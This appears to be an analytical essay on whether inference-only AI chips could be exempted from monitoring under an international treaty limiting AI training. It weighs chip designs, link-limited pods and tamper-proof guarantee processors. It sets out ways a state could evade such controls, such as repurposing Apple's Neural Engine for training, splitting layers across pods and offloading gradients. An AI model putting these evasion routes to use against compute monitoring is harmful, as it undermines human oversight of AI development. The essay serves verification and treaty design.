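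How long a chip stays useful also depends on how programmable it is. The X3 could not mine Monero after the April 2018 change, whereas the X5 and X9, which run programs, should still work under the second version of RandomX, with a smaller advantage. Most inference chips on sale are closer to the X9. OpenAI's Jalapeño, for instance, runs models that OpenAI had not planned for. New model designs might run less efficiently on such a chip, but a smuggler's customer would probably still want it. Only a hard-wired chip like Taalas's is as inflexible as the X3.

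Governments may have more influence over a chip's software. For example, a new kind of model may need a new version of the LPU's compiler. If Nvidia refused to give updates to the holders of diverted chips, those chips would gradually fall behind unless the holders wrote their own software.

Monero's move to ordinary processors would be hard for AI developers to copy. Mining difficulty adjusts to the hardware miners use, so the currency works as well with slow machines as with fast ones, and its developers could choose an algorithm that makes specialised chips nearly pointless. AI developers need the output itself, and a model that ran no better on an AI chip than on an office computer would produce far fewer tokens for the same money.

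Demand for old models is the largest uncertainty. An old model may remain useful for routine work such as transcription for years. It should become less useful for attacking computers as defenders use newer models to find and fix the same flaws first, but it would remain useful against systems that nobody updates.

Officials estimating an illicit stock of chips could therefore stop counting a hard-wired chip once its model is no longer useful to the buyer they worry about. GPUs and programmable inference chips have no such cutoff because they can run newer models.

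## Chips that run models but cannot train them, as a tool for treaties

The same GPU can train a model one week and serve it to customers the next. If governments agreed to limit training, they would have to watch almost every GPU, including the many that only answer chatbot questions. Some researchers think specialised chips could reduce this burden, because countries could hold inference-only chips freely while inspectors counted and watched only the chips that can train. This approach requires a chip that is nearly useless for training, even to a determined government, and among current designs only the hard-wired chip comes close.

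### Less to inspect

No treaty limits training today, but researchers have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban pretraining above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

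*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours strict limits on AI development and also employs Rahman. Inspectors would locate the AI chips, set aside those that cannot support a large training run, and check what the rest are doing. The last step is intrusive, because inspectors might re-run part of a developer's work in a data centre that both sides trust, or read code that a government guards as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The treaty is therefore easier to accept if inspectors can set aside more of the chips.

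Scher and Thiergart list Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Etched's Sohu as examples of chips built for inference, but they doubt that all of these qualify as inference-only, noting that a programmer used Inferentia for training in 2023. To qualify, a chip would have to be impractical for training, even with future methods invented for such chips. Inference-only chips would also have to make up a substantial share of the world's compute. Scher and Thiergart expect development and testing to take at least two years before mass production could start, and they concede that the task may be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible". They are more hopeful about domestic regulation, because companies have fewer resources than states, and their employees may report them.

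### What training needs

One layer of a model multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a grid of parameters, W, to get a new list, y = Wx. In inference the chip passes y to the next layer and can discard x. Training takes more steps:

1. The chip keeps x.
2. After the last layer, it compares the model's prediction with the real next token and measures the error.
3. It sends the error back through the layers. Each layer receives a list, e, that shows how the error would change with each number in y. The layer passes Wᵀe to the layer before it, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.
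4. Each layer calculates its gradient, exᵀ, a grid the size of W that shows how each parameter affected the error. The chip kept x for this step.
5. Chips that worked on different text average their gradients.
6. The chip subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from W.

Most of the arithmetic in training is the same multiplying and adding as in inference. Inference multiplies a layer's weights by its input (Wx). Training does this too, then passes the error back through the layer (Wᵀe) and calculates the gradient for the weights (exᵀ). Each of the three takes two operations per parameter, which gives the factor of six in the European Commission's formula for training compute. A chip that runs models quickly therefore already has most of the arithmetic circuits it needs to train them. It is more likely to lack the memory, numerical precision or links to other chips.

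Keeping x takes a lot of memory. In Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, each token has a list of 16,384 numbers at every layer. Meta trained the model in groups of 128 GPUs, each of which worked on 131,072 tokens at a time. At two bytes per number and 126 layers, one group had to store at least

131,072 × 16,384 × 2 × 126 ≈ 540 GB

of intermediate values. Developers can discard some of them and calculate them again later, which saves memory but costs arithmetic.

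Updating the parameters takes both memory and precision. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so a change of a thousandth is lost in rounding. Developers therefore keep a more precise copy of the parameters, often in 32 bits, even when the chip multiplies in 16 or 8 bits. The usual update method also requires two running averages for each parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the precise copy, the gradient and the two averages take up 128 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, whereas a four-bit copy for inference takes up 4 gigabytes.

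Training also needs much faster links. In the Llama example, each group of 128 GPUs would have to send and receive 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes per second each way. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the same GPUs doing inference need to receive at most 85 kilobytes of tokens per second, which is about 1.5 million times less.

### What each design lacks

None of the makers has published a training test of these chips, so the table follows from what is public about their designs.

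| What training needs | Groq 3 LPU | Sohu, as announced in 2024 | Taalas HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for intermediate values | Very little per chip | Probably enough | Very little |
| Backward pass | Missing in software | Probably missing in hardware | Probably missing in hardware |
| Parameter updates | Missing in software | Missing in software | Impossible, except in the adapter |
| Higher precision | Slow, with help from the host processor | Unclear | Impossible for the fixed parameters |
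| Fast links between chips | Present | Unclear | Unclear |

Memory is the main obstacle to training on the LPU. The 128 gigabytes needed to train a model with 8 billion parameters would fill a rack of 256 LPUs, even without counting intermediate values. The compiler sets the LPU's fixed schedule, which Scher and Thiergart suggest might make such chips unsuitable for training. A state with its own compiler could write a schedule that includes the backward pass.

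OpenAI's Jalapeño would be a worse candidate for unrestricted ownership. It has plenty of HBM and fast links to other chips, so it may be unsuitable for training largely because of its software and number formats.

### Training on Apple's Neural Engine

The best public evidence on whether software restrictions hold comes from phones and laptops. Apple has built its Neural Engine, a matrix accelerator, into iPhone chips since 2017 and into every Mac chip since the M1. Apple lets app developers use it only through its Core ML software, which does not let them train models on it. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) describes how an ordinary program can reach it directly, by an unsupported route that breaks when the operating system changes.

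*ANE Training*, a self-described "weekend research hack", ran both the forward and the backward pass on the engine, but at only 5% to 9% of the engine's peak speed. According to the project, the software was the obstacle and the hardware was always capable.

In *Orion*, Kumaresan (2026) trained a 110-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps in 22 minutes on Apple's M4 Max laptop chip, using its Neural Engine (ANE). The engine fixes a model's parameters when it compiles the program, which should rule out training, because every step changes them. Recompiling took 4.2 seconds per step, but Kumaresan found that he could unload the program, overwrite the parameter file and reload it in about half a second. The laptop's ordinary processor calculated the gradients and updated the parameters. ANEForge's *Training on the ANE* describes other software that does this work on the engine as well.

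These projects show that individuals can get around a software restriction without the chipmaker's help, and a government would have far more resources. AI coding tools make this easier still, since AI already writes some of the fastest code for Jalapeño. But Kimi K2.6 has about 9,000 times as many parameters as Kumaresan's model, which ran on one machine, so he did not have to exchange gradients among thousands of chips.

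### How slow is slow enough?

A chip that trains slowly can still break a treaty if a country owns enough of them. Suppose a country holds a million inference chips, each with the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If they could train at half that speed, as GPUs do in the European Commission's example, they would perform

1 million × 989 trillion × 0.5 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP

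in a year. To keep that total below 10^26 FLOP, the chips would have to be about 160 times slower at training than GPUs. With the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, they would have to be about 16,000 times slower.

The Neural Engine's 5% to 9% of peak is only six to ten times worse than the Commission's 50% for GPUs. That slowdown would be far too small to keep a country within the limits if it could use its whole stock. A government that wanted to keep its customers served might divert only 1% of the chips, in which case a 1.6-fold slowdown would be enough for the higher limit, but the lower one would require a 160-fold slowdown. A large diversion would be easier to notice because services would slow down and more people would know about it, but inspectors who ignored inference chips, as the proposal intends, would be relying on others to notice.

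A state could also make up for missing functions with other processors, as Kumaresan did. Calculating the gradients takes a third of the operations. If a helper processor with a hundredth of the chip's speed did that third, and the chip did the rest, the run would take

2/3 + (1/3 × 100) ≈ 34

times as long as on a chip that could do everything. Offloading therefore costs much more on a fast data-centre chip than on a laptop, where the two processors are closer in speed.

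Some training methods avoid the backward pass. The developer shifts all the parameters slightly in a random direction, runs the model, shifts them the opposite way, runs it again, and keeps the direction that gave the smaller error. With *d* parameters, a random direction captures on average only 1/*d* of the squared gradient, so each step makes roughly 1/*d* of the progress of an ordinary training step. This is far too slow to train a model with billions of parameters from scratch, but it could work for small adjustments, where there are fewer numbers to change and only some directions matter much. An HC1's owner might be able to tune its adapter this way without a GPU, though the underlying model would stay about as capable as before.

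The obvious way to test how well inference chips can train models is to give engineers equal budgets for inference chips and GPUs, and compare how long each set of chips takes to train the same model to the same quality. The engineers should be free to use helper processors, unusual training methods and AI coding tools, because a state would use them. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the LPU, Etched's chips or the HC1. Inspectors would have to repeat the test as training methods improved.

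Comparing chips at equal cost also understates the risk that inference chips pose to a treaty, because a government that cannot obtain uncounted GPUs at any price would accept expensive training on inference chips. Testers should therefore also report the slowdown per chip, which negotiators could compare with the number of chips each country holds.

### Limiting the links instead

Since training needs much more communication between chips than inference does, negotiators could limit the links between chips rather than the chips themselves. The draft treaty notes that chips joined by slow cables could, with 2025 methods, do inference but not training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes pods, which are fixed groups of chips with fast links inside and very slow links to the outside.

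Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with pods of 128 H100s, enough to run a large model. Each pod needs 131 gigabytes per second for ordinary training. Developers could reduce this to about 13 megabytes per second by compressing gradients about a hundredfold and exchanging them a hundredth as often. To slow even that training by a factor of 100, Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction, which still leaves room for 85 kilobytes of tokens per second.

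A cheater could also split the model's layers among the pods, so that only the values passed between layers have to cross the slow links. If those values are 5,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, a link of one megabit per second can carry 12.5 tokens per second, while Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

Loading the model over such a slow link would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose a switch that opens a fast connection now and then, perhaps every 48 hours. Cheaters could exchange gradients while it is open, but at Llama's pace each pod would take about 28,000 training steps between openings, and the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite went no further than 500 steps between exchanges. Slow links would also block services that produce images or video.

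Limits on links between pods do not prevent training inside a pod. At half their peak speed, 128 H100s with no outside connection reach 10^24 FLOP in about 183 days, so enforcing the draft treaty's limit would require smaller pods. The same chips would take about 50 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The pod size also has to suit the chip, because LPUs have so little memory that 128 of them could not run a trillion-parameter model.

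Earlier proposals set much looser limits. Ansari describes one, discussed in connection with a BIS request for comment, that would limit links outside an authorised pod to one gigabyte per second, about 76 times the 13 megabytes per second that might be enough for low-communication training. Chips with built-in limits of this kind don't exist yet, and Ansari rates them as speculative.

Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP spread over small sites with ordinary 100-megabit internet connections costs about three times as much as in one data centre. At 10 megabits, the hardware cost rises from $31 million to $2.8 billion. A one-megabit limit would therefore make such runs much more expensive, but Rahman doubts that anyone could enforce a limit on internet connections, since any site can order faster broadband. He prefers chip tracking and whistleblower programmes. Scher and Thiergart's version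 of the limit depends on inspectors and cameras in the data centre, and possibly on metal enclosures that block hidden radio links.

Inspectors could apply link limits to existing GPUs, and Scher and Thiergart think this would take less than two years to arrange. But a country that left the treaty could restore its fast links within days by changing the network equipment. If it had hard-wired chips instead, it would have to make or buy new chips before it could train anything.

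### A guard inside the chip's case

General-purpose chips could also enforce the distinction between training and inference. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, "guarantee" processor that monitors everything going in and out. Each intermediate result would carry a signed record of the computation that produced it, so the processors could add up the FLOP used to train a model. They could then halt large training runs that lack a licence.

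Authorities could also sign particular models as safe to run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that signing the most popular ones would let most chips meant for inference operate without a licence, and only owners who wanted to develop models would need one. A GPU would then behave like an inference-only chip until governments changed the rule. The same processors could limit cluster size by encrypting a cluster's traffic so that only approved chips could read it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this encrypted cluster formation.

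Ansari cites an estimate that such a lock would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Scher and Thiergart think that adding a processor and a case to existing chips could take one to three years. A state that holds the chips can also attack the lock, as Kumaresan and others got round Apple's, though Apple did not design its restriction to resist governments. The HC1 has no such lock to break, because it lacks the circuits for changing its parameters.

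*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests a small tax on general-purpose consumer chips as a cheaper measure. The tax would give makers a reason to sell chips with limited functions, like those in games consoles, to people who need nothing more, and nobody would have to prove that training on these chips was impossible.

### When running the model is the danger

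Unrestricted ownership of inference-only chips makes sense only if training is the main source of risk. Scher and Thiergart themselves expect substantial danger from running models that already exist. A million chips with the H100's speed, running at 10% of peak, could produce about 250 million tokens per second from a model with 200 billion active parameters, enough to run five million copies at 50 tokens per second each. If the model were good at breaking into computers or at AI research, a treaty that ignored those chips would miss the main threat. The chips could also generate rollouts and synthetic data for a training run elsewhere.

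*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a treaty that would restrict research as well as training. Inspectors would run classifiers on prompts and outputs to detect forbidden work. Because inference needs relatively few chips, they would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters. Such a treaty would therefore require monitoring inference-only chips too.

A hard-wired chip could meet part of this objection, because its owner can run only the model inside it. Governments could approve a model, allow any number of chips that contain it, and control the factories that make them. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors of guarantee processors take about one in a thousand finished devices for testing and image some of them in detail. Inspectors could do the same with hard-wired chips to check that the wiring matches the approved model. If a factory slipped in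 1,000 altered chips, the chance that the sample would include at least one is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

Approval would be hard to withdraw, however, and Petrie and colleagues warn that the full danger of a model may become clear only long after its release. Negotiators would therefore have to either limit approval to models well below the frontier or cap the number of inference chips in each country. A cap would require counting chips, which the proposal was meant to avoid, but inspectors would still not need to read anyone's code.
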